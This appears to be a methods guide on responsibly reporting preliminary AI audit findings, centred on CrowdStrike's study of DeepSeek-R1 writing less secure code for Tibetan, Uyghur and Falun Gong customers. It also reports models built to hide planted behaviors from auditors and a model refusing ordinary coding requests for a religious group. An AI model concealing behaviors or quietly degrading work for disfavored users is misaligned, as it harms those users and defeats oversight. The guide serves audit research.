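# Responsible reporting of preliminary AI audit findings about groups, politicians and companies

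## What a preliminary audit finding is and whom it can implicate

Suppose a university group tests a language model, M, and finds that it writes worse answers for members of a religion, F. The group sent M 200 pairs of requests for career advice. The requests in each pair were identical, except that one writer mentioned belonging to F and the other a different faith. In 116 pairs, the member of F got the weaker answer. Nobody outside the group has repeated the test, and the group has not yet tried other wordings.

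The example is invented, but auditors of AI models do get results like it. Such a result is a preliminary signal. It suggests that a model behaves differently toward some group, person or company, but neither further tests nor other researchers have confirmed it. An auditor is anyone who tests a model and reports on its behavior, inside or outside the developer (the organization that trained the model). Anthropic, for instance, has published a test of political even-handedness that it ran on its own Claude models and other developers' models. Real signals have concerned religions, politicians, companies and governments. One came from the security company CrowdStrike, which tested whether the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 writes less secure code when a prompt mentions subjects sensitive to the Chinese government.

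Publishing the finding about F could warn its members and push the developer to fix the model, but it could also spread a mistake. If the difference came from chance or a quirk of the scoring, the finding is a false positive, a signal with no real difference in behavior behind it. Publishing it would then falsely tell F's members that a product slights them, and everyone else that a named company discriminates. How far to trust a signal depends first on how the auditor got it.

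### How auditors find such signals

The group in the example used paired prompts, which are identical except for one detail. An auditor can then trace a difference in the answers to that detail. Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so auditors usually have a second language model, called a model judge, score them.

Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) ran the closest real counterpart in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*. Their simulated user had belonged to one religion all their life, felt drawn toward another, and wanted the model's thoughts; the researchers then swapped the two religions. They used 14 religious categories, including atheists and agnostics, which gave 14 × 13 = 182 ordered pairs and 3,640 answers from 20 models. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 rated each answer from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it). Each religion therefore has a mean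 score for joining, J, and one for leaving, L. A model's asymmetry is the average of |J − L| over all the religions, and zero would mean that the model treats joining and leaving alike for every religion. All 20 models showed some asymmetry.

A score of this kind depends on the judge, so the choice of judge can change how a named company's model looks. Six people rated 28 of the answers, and GPT 5.4 came within one point of their consensus 88% of the time. But on answers from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it differed from them by 0.8 points on average. Those answers often recommended blending the two faiths, and the humans and the judge disagreed on whether blending counts as encouragement. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* records a similar problem. When the company re-scored 250 prompts with GPT-5 in place of Claude, the two judges differed most on Meta's Llama 4.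 GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair as even-handed even though one of the answers was neutral in tone but had not done what the user asked.

Paired prompts also require the auditor to suspect a particular problem first, while an automated auditing agent, a language model that probes another model on its own, can search for problems without that starting point. In Petri, an open-source example, one model plays out scenarios with the model under test, and a judge scores the transcripts. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 and has since handed its development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs.

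*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents on 56 models, each built with one of 14 hidden behaviors and trained not to admit to it. An agent investigated each model and then submitted ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access and in 58.0% with the best extra tool. A successful run could include nine wrong guesses, and outside the laboratory there is no answer key to show which guess is right. Some tools also produced false leads. One that pushed a model's internal activity toward "honesty" often led models to confess to misbehavior they did not have, so an auditor should put little weight on a model's confession.

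The last method is to examine a model's internal activity. Auditors who can download a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can search the model for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable ideas. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared the features of two unrelated models. They ran the same text through both and trained a small extra network, a crosscoder, to reconstruct the activity of both from a single dictionary of features. They reserved part of the dictionary for features that only one of the two models could use, to make differences between the models easier to find.

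Researchers comparing Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct found a feature in Qwen that they called "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party, and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. They then strengthened and weakened each feature while the model was answering. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced something like propaganda when they strengthened its CCP feature and a more truthful answer when they weakened it. They also found a feature similar to Qwen's in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small DeepSeek model, when they compared it with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

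This is better evidence than a stack of transcripts because changing the feature changed the answers. But most of the features that the method flagged as exclusive to one model reflected no meaningful difference in behavior, and Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method only as a first screen, to be followed by verification. They also make no claim about where the features came from, which matters a great deal for DeepSeek. The company built this model on Qwen3-8B, where the first comparison had already found such a feature, so it may have added the feature, inherited it from Alibaba, or both.

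### The developer, the host, the target and the beneficiary

That uncertainty is partly about whom the finding implicates. A report on a model can implicate its developer and its host (the company that runs the model on its servers and gives users access). It can also implicate the target (the group, person or company that the model appears to treat worse) and the beneficiary (the person, company or government that it appears to favor). These roles overlap. DeepSeek both develops and hosts DeepSeek-R1, while Amazon hosts a copy on its cloud service, AWS, because DeepSeek published the weights for anyone to run.

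Readers tend to overlook the host, which can change what users see without changing the model's weights. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), filters on DeepSeek's servers monitor prompts and answers in its official app, and interrupt or overwrite answers on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that sensitive prompts sent to Alibaba's Qwen3 Max through a cloud service returned error messages, which suggests that a filter blocked them before they reached the model.

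In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) measured how much this matters by putting 100 questions on China-sensitive topics to eight systems. Two of these were DeepSeek-R1, one on DeepSeek's own website, which they call the publicly released model, and the other on AWS. There is no agreed standard for a correct answer on such topics, so they compared each system's answers with those of the others. Software placed every answer in a mathematical space where answers with similar meanings lie close together, and a system's score on a question was the average distance from its answer to the others. An AI model also rated the answers for traits such as evasiveness and refusal.

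DeepSeek's own version diverged from the comparison models in every category of question, but the AWS copy did not. On 100 questions about sensitive American topics, the two versions were nearly indistinguishable, and neither stood out. Similarly, on 50 questions about Meta, the company's chatbot diverged, but the open version of Llama 4, its underlying model, did not.

A headline that "DeepSeek-R1 censors answers about China" would thus mislead a company that uses the AWS copy, and might wrongly implicate Amazon. But the AWS result doesn't show that the weights are free of censorship. It shows that one copy answered one set of questions much like the comparison models, which were mostly Western, and Arbabi and Kerschbaum say that a different set of models could give different results. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites research in which DeepSeek-R1's censorship carried over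 to smaller models trained on its answers. If those answers came from the weights alone, a filter on DeepSeek's website could not by itself explain this. Jiralerspong and Bricken also found their feature in downloaded weights. A finding should therefore name the deployment (which version, on whose servers, on what date) along with the model.

In the Meta experiment, DeepSeek-R1 also diverged on the questions about censorship by Meta, which have nothing directly to do with China. The topic of censorship probably makes the system cautious, whoever is doing the censoring. But someone looking for a beneficiary could read the result as DeepSeek protecting Meta.

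### Four claims that readers run together

"Model M writes worse answers for members of F" sounds like one claim. Readers commonly take four from it:

1. **Output.** M gave these answers to these prompts, and the answers for F were worse.
2. **Disposition.** M does this reliably, and would do it again with other wordings and other users.
3. **Cause.** M's training made it behave this way.
4. **Intent.** Someone wanted M to behave this way.

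Each needs its own evidence, and evidence for one does little for the next.

To support the first claim, an auditor needs the prompts, the answers, and a record of which deployment produced them. Even these can be missing. *MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) sets out a sensible design for testing anti-Muslim bias, with prompts that differ only in whether they mention a Muslim, Christian, Jewish, Hindu or secular person. Its abstract presents results for six models as findings, so someone who reads only the abstract will not know that the limitations section calls the numbers "placeholders". Until real results replace them, the paper offers no evidence for even the lowest claim.

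Developers usually dispute whether an output reflects the model's disposition. When Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called Musk the greatest person in modern history, Musk did not deny the output but blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning that users had manipulated the system into saying it. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* objected that the questions had seemed straightforward. Screenshots cannot settle that argument, but repeatedly asking many neutral questions about Musk and comparable people could. Israelsen and colleagues ran tests of this kind on religion and found a pattern that persisted across different phrasings and repeated runs. They still declined to call it bias, since some religions do not accept converts and a model that discourages joining them may be right. Repeated testing can show that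 a difference is reliable, but whether it is unfair is a separate judgment.

Training, the subject of the third claim, is only one of several possible causes. In February 2025, Grok stopped using sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An auditor who had only the answers might well have written that xAI had trained Grok to protect its owner. That explanation would have been false, even though the answers were real. Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that someone had added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. Users could find the line because xAI makes Grok's system prompts public, and the company removed it after they pointed it out.

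Where training is the cause, outsiders can rarely tell which part of it is responsible. Israelsen and colleagues found that differences between models accounted for over 35% of the variation in scores. They thought the original training text alone was unlikely to explain this, so they "suppose" that later training plays a crucial role. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) had more direct evidence. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, they compared versions of models from before and after instruction tuning, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They swapped the names of politicians, countries and companies into otherwise identical sentences and found the same preferences in both versions, a little weaker after tuning. This suggests that the preferences come from the original text, though they don't attribute the effect to a single stage.

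Claims about intent are the hardest to support from outside a company, because a model's answers carry almost no information about it. xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had changed Grok's prompt without asking anyone, thinking it would help, and that Musk, one of the two men the change shielded, was not involved. If he is right, the change reflects one employee's intent rather than the company's or Musk's. But his account comes from the company with the most to lose, and confirming or refuting it would take internal records or testimony, not tests of Grok.

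An audit may sometimes find behavior that no one intended. Arbabi and Kerschbaum trained a small Llama model on answers from DeepSeek's own service, and its answers to China-sensitive questions began to diverge after as little as one pass through the data. A developer that trained on another model's answers to save money could accidentally give its own model the same evasiveness.

This confusion can hurt the beneficiary most, because readers easily take "M favors company C" to mean "C arranged it". One of the hidden behaviors that researchers planted in *AuditBench* is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and Russia had nothing to do with it. Elbouanani and colleagues found a preference that nobody had planted. Among 1,200 companies, Google received the most favorable treatment, on average 0.82 standard deviations above the mean company in the same sentence. The 16 models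 came from the Llama, Qwen, Aya and Mistral families, none of which Google makes. A company can top such a list without knowing that it exists, and an auditor who hints that the company was involved may also face a defamation claim.

### What the auditor has to decide

The group that tested M now has to make three decisions. The first is how to word the finding. "M writes worse answers for members of F" describes a general tendency, but a result of 116 pairs out of 200, with one wording, supports only a claim about those outputs and a suspicion about the tendency. The second is when to disclose the finding and to whom: the developer, the host, representatives of F, the public, or some of them before the others. A private warning to the developer may fix nothing if a host's filter is at fault. The third is what data to release. Other researchers could use the prompts, answers and scores to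 expose a false positive within days, but the same files may contain two hundred pieces of text about a religious minority, some of them insulting, that anyone could quote.

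## How strong a weak signal is: the DeepSeek code study worked through

All three decisions depend on how likely the finding is to be true, which an auditor can often estimate roughly. CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek-R1 is a good case to practice on. The company published enough figures for an outsider to redo part of the arithmetic, two researchers tried to repeat the test and failed, and two other companies later ran similar tests.

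### What CrowdStrike tested and found

CrowdStrike's results became public nine weeks before its method. The Washington Post reported the results on 16 September 2025, according to Stratfor's *DeepSeek's Chatbot Writes Code With More Security Flaws for Politically Sensitive Groups* (2025). OODA Loop's *AI firm DeepSeek writes less-secure code for groups China disfavors* reports that CrowdStrike had shared them exclusively with the newspaper. CrowdStrike published the method on 20 November in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025).

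CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in ten security categories, such as database access and cryptography. It ran the full DeepSeek-R1 from its downloaded weights, so no filter on DeepSeek's servers could affect the answers. The system prompt described the model as a coding assistant, and most versions added a phrase about the customer, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The phrase had nothing to do with the task, so a model without bias should write equally secure code with or without it. CrowdStrike used 121 versions of the system prompt, which it calls configurations, and ran each one five times on every task, for a total of 121 × 50 × 5 = 30,250 responses per model.

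A model judge scored each response from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check the judge, a person scored 85 randomly chosen responses by the same criteria. The judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of responses when the prompt had no added phrase, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike wrote that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs (a mostly Muslim minority in western China) and Falun Gong (a spiritual movement that China bans) led to significantly less secure code. A smaller model, built by training Llama on DeepSeek-R1's answers, showed largely the same pattern, often more strongly.

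DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always fulfilled them. Its written reasoning sometimes contained a detailed plan for the code, followed by a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike had added no filter, so it concluded that the refusals came from the model's weights.

In a follow-up, the researchers combined several of the triggers in one request for a complete web application for Uyghurs. They repeated the request multiple times and found severe flaws every time, including an administrator's page that anyone could open. A website for a football fan club also had flaws, but milder ones.

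CrowdStrike said it did not have enough information to explain the pattern, and thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained its model to write insecure code. It guessed that the cause was emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one thing has harmful side effects elsewhere. Training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line might have tied words like "Uyghurs" to bad things in general, including bad code. The Post's report, which Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* reproduces at length, also raised the possibilities of sabotage on government orders and a shortage of good code from places like Tibet in the training data.

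### Whether chance could produce the Tibet result

Each configuration has 50 × 5 = 250 responses, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable responses and 19% is 47 or 48. To see whether chance could produce such a gap, divide it by its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap to expect from chance alone:

z = (0.272 − 0.190) / √(0.231 × 0.769 × (1/250 + 1/250)) ≈ 2.2

Here 0.231 is the average of the two rates, and 0.769 is 1 minus that average. If the phrase had no effect and the responses were independent of one another, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would appear about 3% of the time (p ≈ 0.03). This is below the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The finding about religion F is about equally strong. If there were no real difference, the member of F would be expected to get the weaker answer in about 100 of 200 pairs. The observed count was 116, which gives a z of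 about 2.3.

But the Tibet prompt differs from the baseline prompt in two ways: it mentions Tibet, and it asks for an industrial control system. The figures in the September press help to separate these effects because their baseline was a request for an industrial control system that named no group. According to the extract on Slashdot, 22.8% of responses to that request had flaws. That is exactly 57 out of 250, which suggests that it is the rate for a single configuration. Measured against this baseline, Tibet adds 11 vulnerable responses, z falls to about 1.1, and p rises to 0.26, so chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in four. Nearly half of the published rise may therefore come from asking for an industrial control system.

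The press also reported that 42.1% of responses were unsafe when the Islamic State was to run the same system. No whole number out of 250 gives 42.1%, so CrowdStrike probably left refusals out of the count. DeepSeek-R1 refused 61% of requests for the Islamic State, which would leave about 98 responses to score. Even with that smaller sample, z is about 3.6 and p about 0.0003. This is the strongest gap among the published rates, but it is weak evidence of loyalty to Beijing, because Western models won't help the Islamic State either. A model that writes worse code for any group with a bad reputation in its training data would produce the same result.

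### Looking in 120 places

The Tibet configuration was one of 120 that CrowdStrike could compare with the baseline. If none of the added phrases had any effect, about 0.05 × 120 = 6 of those comparisons would still be significant at the 5% level. If the true rate were 19% everywhere, the highest of the 121 measured rates, each based on 250 responses, would still typically be about 25%. A researcher who picks the most striking configuration will therefore tend to pick one whose measured rate is above its true rate.

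The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 120 comparisons, the threshold becomes 0.05/120, or about 0.0004. To pass, a configuration would need a vulnerability rate of about 33%, well above Tibet's 27.2%.

Bonferroni guards against even one false positive, which can be too strict for a first search. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false positives among the results an auditor flags. The auditor ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/m, and flags everything up to that rank. With 120 comparisons, a p-value of 0.03 can pass only if at least 72 of them are significant at the ordinary 5% level. CrowdStrike reported significant effects for "several" modifiers, which sounds like far fewer.

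In *Identity or Prompt Noise?*, Eren, Barron and colleagues (2026) showed how easily raw differences mislead. They assigned seven models personas from 112 countries, 234 occupations and 20 gender labels, and had them write 30.7 million Python programs. In 12 of 14 combinations of model and benchmark, the code varied more between countries than between occupations or genders.

To find out how much of this variation was noise, they shuffled the results among the personas within each task 1,000 times, which removes any real connection between persona and code. The median variation between countries was 1.00 times that in the shuffled data, so it was no larger than chance would produce. Countries had looked most variable because each had fewer programs. For occupations the ratio was 1.29, a small difference in how the code was written that did not consistently affect whether it worked. Without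 the shuffling, an auditor could have reported that the models treat nationalities differently.

A test of security flaws had a similar result. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) used an automatic scanner called Bandit to check code from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and found no systematic pattern across personas. The scanner found between 34 and 71 problems per persona, with 48 for a neutral prompt, so someone who reported only the two extremes could still say that one kind of user gets twice as many flaws as another. Neither study tested DeepSeek-R1, so they don't contradict CrowdStrike's finding.

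CrowdStrike's full data may also provide much stronger evidence than its one published comparison. Its list of phrases has 12 kinds of customer and 9 geopolitical phrases, counting "none" as an option in each. These make 108 combinations, and 13 named organizations bring the total to 121. Each geopolitical phrase appears in 12 combinations, or 12 × 250 = 3,000 responses. If mentioning Tibet added the same 4.4 points for every kind of customer, pooling those responses would give a z of about 3.9 and a p of about 0.0001. With only eight geopolitical phrases to test, the Bonferroni threshold would also be much looser, at 0.006.

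Pooled results like these could settle the matter. CrowdStrike may have calculated them, since it called the effects of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong significant, but it published neither the pooled rates nor the tests supporting that claim. Readers have the result for only one of the twelve Tibet configurations, and it may or may not be typical.

### Five runs of one task

All these calculations treat the responses as independent, but they aren't, because the five responses to each task share its difficulty. A model may fail a hard task nearly every time and an easy one almost never. If all five runs of a task always came out the same way, the 250 responses would provide only as much information as 50 independent ones.

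CrowdStrike used the same 50 tasks in every configuration, so an auditor can compare the results for each task with and without the phrase. This cancels out differences in difficulty between tasks. The strength of the signal then depends on how many tasks had worse results with the phrase.

The Tibet configuration had about 20 more vulnerable responses than the baseline, and its 27.2% rate would be the same however those responses were spread across tasks. Four tasks that went from always secure to always vulnerable would account for all of them. That would be weak evidence, because if each change were equally likely to go either way, all four would go in the same direction one time in eight. Twenty tasks that each got slightly worse, with few getting better, would be much stronger evidence, and would also suggest that the effect extends to other kinds of code.

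Pooling has the same problem, because the three thousand responses about Tibet still come from only 50 tasks. The z of 3.9 is therefore also too high if a few unusual tasks produced most of the gap. Eren and colleagues avoided part of the problem by shuffling only within tasks. CrowdStrike could do the same by randomly swapping the "Tibet" and "no phrase" labels within each task and counting how often the shuffled data showed a gap as large as the real one. To allow for the correlation between runs, it should swap all five runs of a task together.

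### How the judge could create a gap

An accuracy of 91% means that the judge was wrong about roughly 8 of the 85 responses. If it makes such mistakes equally often in every configuration, they tend to shrink a real gap rather than create a false one, because some secure code is counted as vulnerable and some vulnerable code as secure.

A judge whose mistakes depend on the group is more dangerous. Code for a Tibetan organization may contain the word "Tibet" in its comments or page titles, and the judge may grade it more harshly as a result. Suppose the true rate was 19% in both configurations, but the judge wrongly flagged an extra tenth of the secure code in the Tibet one. The measured rate for Tibet would rise by 0.10 × 81%, or about 8 points, which is the whole published gap.

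Eighty-five checks are too few to rule this out. If CrowdStrike drew them evenly from all the configurations, only about eight concerned Tibet in any context, and probably at most one came from the configuration with the 27.2% rate.

Model judges react to irrelevant wording. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) tested how their verdicts on code changed with the words around it. Meta's Llama 4 wrongly called secure C and C++ code vulnerable 91% of the time with neutral wording, but 57% when the prompt framed the code positively. The rate was 83% with a favorable cue about reputation and 96% with an unfavorable one. Llama 4 was a poor judge to begin with, since it flagged secure and vulnerable code about equally often, and CrowdStrike's judge did far better when checked against its human annotator. But overall accuracy doesn't show whether a judge treats groups alike. An auditor could test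 that by swapping only the group's name in finished code and checking whether the scores change.

### Attempts to repeat the study

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* describes four attempts to reproduce the effect. The researcher, who posts as gersonkroiz, worked with Aditya Singh in MATS, a program that trains new AI safety researchers under experienced mentors.

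They first copied CrowdStrike's approach on a smaller scale, with two of its prominent triggers, a control, 20 tasks and five runs of each. A model judge scored the code from 1 to 5. Next they asked the judge simpler yes-or-no questions, such as whether the code was open to SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query. Then they tested whether the triggers made DeepSeek-R1 worse at programming in general. Finally, they ran the triggers on 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a test set from Meta and CrowdStrike that uses an automatic code scanner instead of a model judge. None of the four tests showed a noticeable difference. In one part of the general programming test, the model solved the problems normally even for a company that promoted Falun Gong's ideology. It began to refuse only when the prompt called the group terrorist.

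The first attempt was too small to refute CrowdStrike. With 100 responses per condition, it had only about a 28% chance of finding a significant difference if the true rates were 19% and 27.2%. The fourth attempt was a better test. At the same rates, its chance would be about 64% if each condition received all 282 samples. But its chance of detecting the smaller gap that remains when both prompts mention an industrial control system would be only about 23%.

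The high baseline was also a problem. In one experiment, the judge rated 85% of DeepSeek-R1's code vulnerable with no trigger, over four times CrowdStrike's rate. A commenter who read the responses agreed that the code was insecure, so the high rate may not have been a judging error. The tasks may have been harder, or the two teams may have used different thresholds for calling code vulnerable; this team's was a score of 3 or more. Either way, the baseline left little room for a trigger to raise the rate. CrowdStrike's Tibet phrase raised the odds of vulnerable code by a factor of about 1.6. The same factor would raise an 85% baseline only to about 90%, a difference that a test with 100 responses per condition would usually miss.

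gersonkroiz was careful about this. He wrote that the failure might be an artifact of the team's approach, that neither of them had a background in security, and that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its design that might matter. They had to write their own tasks and judge prompts, and he could only guess whether CrowdStrike had used one set of scoring rules for everything. What the attempt does show is that the effect is not so large and general that any reasonable version of the test reveals it.

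Two later tests found related effects in other models. The first is in the technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026). Booz Allen, a consulting company that works for the US government, tested four Chinese models and one American model with prompts based partly on CrowdStrike's. When the customer was a US federal agency, three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code, with increases of 130%, 20% and 5%. The fourth, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, stayed about the same.

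Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder had the largest increase, so the increase for DeepSeek's newer V4-Pro was at most 20%. Because of refusals, Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs. Spread evenly over five models and 27 customer phrases, that would be fewer than eight runs per pairing, too few for a 5% change to mean anything. Booz Allen repeated its key tests up to 15 times, which is still few. Its phrases also included Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, but its chart of changes in vulnerability covers only the US agency. The test therefore doesn't show whether CrowdStrike's original effect holds up.

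The second study, *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026), is a case study by the company Hirundo that avoids two of the weaknesses in CrowdStrike's design. Hirundo had Qwen3-Coder build the same small web service 190 times for each of several customers, then attacked the running services with ready-made exploits, so the main result did not depend on a model's rating of the code. It also compared customers of the same kind. Services for "a US defense contractor" were 19% more likely to be hackable than those for "a Chinese defense contractor". When the customer was a Hong Kong democracy group, the chance that one user could read the other users' secrets was 28% higher.

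A 19% increase is more convincing when the starting rate is higher. With 190 services per customer, a rise from 30% to 35.7% gives a z of only 1.2, while a rise from 70% to 83.3% gives about 3.1. The headline results also switch between two measures, hackable services and leaked secrets, and between different comparison customers, which makes a chance finding more likely. Every service came from a single task, so the result may not apply to other code. Hirundo also has a product to promote, a version of Qwen3-Coder from which it says it removed the Communist Party's influence and, with it, the gaps.

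Neither company tested DeepSeek-R1. Their results make it more plausible that a customer's identity can affect the security of a Chinese model's code, but they are only indirect evidence about Tibet and DeepSeek-R1.

### The chance that a flagged bias is real

A p-value of 0.03 does not mean that the bias has a 97% chance of being real. It says how often chance would produce such a result if there were no bias. To get from there to the probability that the bias is real, an auditor also needs a prior, which is the probability before seeing the data, and the power of the test. Bayes' rule combines them:

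P(real | flagged) = (prior × power) / (prior × power + (1 − prior) × false-positive rate)

Suppose auditors test 1,000 suspected biases, of which 50 (5%) are real. A test with 80% power flags 40 of the real ones. With a false-positive rate of 5%, it also flags about 47 of the 950 that are not real. If the auditors published all of the roughly 87 flagged biases, only 40 of their findings (46%) would be correct.

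The answer changes a great deal with the inputs:

| Situation | Prior | Power | False-positive rate | Chance that the flagged bias is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 5% | 80% | 5% | 46% |
| A small test | 5% | 28% | 5% | 23% |
| A test with hidden flaws | 5% | 80% | 20% | 17% |
| A suspicion with good grounds | 30% | 80% | 5% | 87% |
| Two independent tests, both positive | 5% | 80% each | 5% each | 93% |

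Nobody can measure the prior precisely. For CrowdStrike's finding, 5% may be too low, because DeepSeek's models are known to treat the same subjects differently in conversation, and the search targeted those subjects rather than random ones. But censoring answers about Tibet is very different from writing weaker code for Tibetans. An auditor who is unsure can calculate the result for several priors and see whether the decision to publish changes. If a finding is worth publishing only when the prior is as high as 30%, readers should know that it depends on a suspicion the auditor already had.

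The false-positive rate is also easy to underestimate. The 5% accounts only for chance in a single comparison that the auditor chose in advance. A biased judge or an odd choice of wording raises the rate, and so does testing many comparisons. If an auditor runs 120 independent comparisons and there are no real effects, the probability that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95^120, or 99.8%.

The same calculation applies to failed replications. Suppose the chance of a real effect is 46% and a second test with 28% power finds nothing. That failure would occur 72% of the time if the effect were real and 95% of the time if it were not, so it lowers the chance only to about 39%. If the second test had 64% power, the chance would fall to about 24%. On these assumptions, the MATS team's first attempt should hardly change anyone's mind. The run on CyberSecEval deserves more weight, provided its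 scanner could detect the kinds of flaws that CrowdStrike's judge flagged.

### What makes a signal stronger

The most effective remedy, shown in the table's last row, is a second independent test, which the group that tested M could run cheaply. If the member of F really gets the weaker answer 58% of the time, as in the first 200 pairs, about 300 new pairs would give 80% power. The group should plan for more, because a result striking enough to get noticed is probably partly due to luck. If the true figure is 55%, the group needs about 780 pairs for the same power.

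The new test should not share the flaws of the old one. If the judge is biased against the way the answers for F are written, the same bias will affect 780 new pairs, and the second result will add confidence without adding evidence. A second judge from another developer helps, especially if the auditor removes the group's name from the answers before scoring. Where possible, it is better still to use an outcome that needs no judge, such as Hirundo's working attacks. Automatic scanners apply the same rules whoever the customer is, but Booz Allen reported that standard scanners missed many of the flaws in its study.

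Matched controls help avoid a different error, blaming the group when some other feature of the prompt is responsible. Adding "based in Tibet" makes a prompt longer and introduces a place that is remote and mountainous. A commenter on Slashdot suggested that any irrelevant detail might distract the model and make its code worse. A phrase like "based in Nepal" would test much of this. For Falun Gong, a suitable control would be a small religious movement that Beijing doesn't oppose. Several controls are better than one, because Nepal may have quirks of its own. Booz Allen used matched controls to study refusals, pairing requests about China with nearly identical ones about Russia.

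After calibration, Eren and colleagues found significant differences between gender personas in 7 of 14 combinations of model and benchmark. When they grouped the same personas by the noun in the phrase instead of by gender, they found significant differences in 6 of 14. The gender effect might therefore be an effect of word choice, and their design could not separate the two.

Held-out prompts guard against false positives that come from searching through many phrases. CrowdStrike could have used 25 of its tasks to find which phrases seemed to matter, then tested only those phrases on the other 25. A phrase that stood out by chance in the first half would probably not stand out in the second. CrowdStrike's follow-up with the Uyghur web application came closer to this, since it used a new task and a football fan club for comparison. But CrowdStrike combined several triggers in one prompt,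 so we can't tell which of them mattered, and it gave no rates for the fan club to compare with those for the Uyghur site.

Preregistration lets outsiders check that the auditor did this. Before collecting new data, the auditor publicly records the hypothesis, the prompts, the judge, the sample size and the threshold for success. The group testing M might record that it expects weaker answers for members of F and will test this on 780 new pairs at the 5% level. Without a record, readers can't know how many other tests the group ran. A result of 116 out of 200 is mildly surprising if F was the only religion tested, but if the group tested 14 religions and reported the worst result, it had about a one-in-three chance of finding one that extreme even with no bias.

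### Differences that depend on the comparison models

More data and better controls cannot settle what counts as normal. To call a model unusual, an auditor has to compare it with other models, and the choice of those models can create or hide a finding. Arbabi and Kerschbaum's scores for DeepSeek had this limitation, and *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) showed how it works inside a model.

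The researchers built what they call an atlas, a shared dictionary of features learned from the internal activity of Llama, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo. They then tried to use it to reconstruct the activity of a fifth model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Whatever the dictionary could not reconstruct was, by definition, something the four reference models did not cover. In that remainder they found a cluster of features connected with emergency powers, media suspensions during unrest, and law-and-order arguments that give little weight to individual rights.

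The cluster affected what Qwen wrote. On one set of political prompts, Qwen originally refused every time, and suppressing the cluster reduced refusals to 64%. On another set, it framed every answer around law and order, and suppressing the cluster reduced that share to 42%. Suppression left the answers to a hundred unrelated prompts, about subjects like mathematics and recipes, essentially unchanged.

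Wu and Che nevertheless describe this as a finding about Qwen relative to those four models. When they included Qwen among the models used to build a dictionary, that dictionary reconstructed Qwen far better, and the error in predicting its next word was about a seventh as large. They add that a panel with models trained more like Qwen might have absorbed the political features into the shared dictionary. The "unusual" cluster would then have disappeared from the remainder even though Qwen had not changed. Conversely, if all the reference models share a bias, the method treats it as normal and will not flag it in a new model.

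They recommend that anyone who reports a sensitive finding about a religious, national or political group should say which models were compared. CrowdStrike's central comparison is less exposed to this problem, because it compares DeepSeek-R1 with itself, with and without a trigger phrase. But supporting the further suggestion that the problem is specific to Chinese models, or to DeepSeek, requires testing other models with the same phrases. CrowdStrike tested two Western models but published their rates of vulnerable code only for prompts without trigger phrases. Readers can see that those models almost always wrote code for Falun Gong, but not whether that code was less secure than usual.

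## How drug-safety agencies publish unconfirmed signals

Stronger tests take time, and people keep using the model while the auditor runs them. Drug regulators have faced a similar problem for decades. Trials before a drug's approval are usually too small to reveal rare side effects, so regulators keep collecting reports of suspected harm once the drug is on sale. Most of these reports prove little on their own, but the American and European agencies publish some of the resulting suspicions, naming the product, before anyone knows whether they are right.

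### What a signal is and what happens to it

In drug safety, a signal is a suspicion that someone has judged worth checking. *The Reporting of a Disproportionality Analysis for Drug Safety Signal Detection* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024) adapts its definition from CIOMS, an international council that drafts guidance on medical research. Under this definition, the information must suggest a new, potentially causal link between a medicine and an event, or a new aspect of a known link, and must be sufficient to justify steps to verify it. The World Health Organization's older definition omits the second condition. It requires only reported information on a possible causal link that was previously unknown or poorly documented, usually from more than one report.

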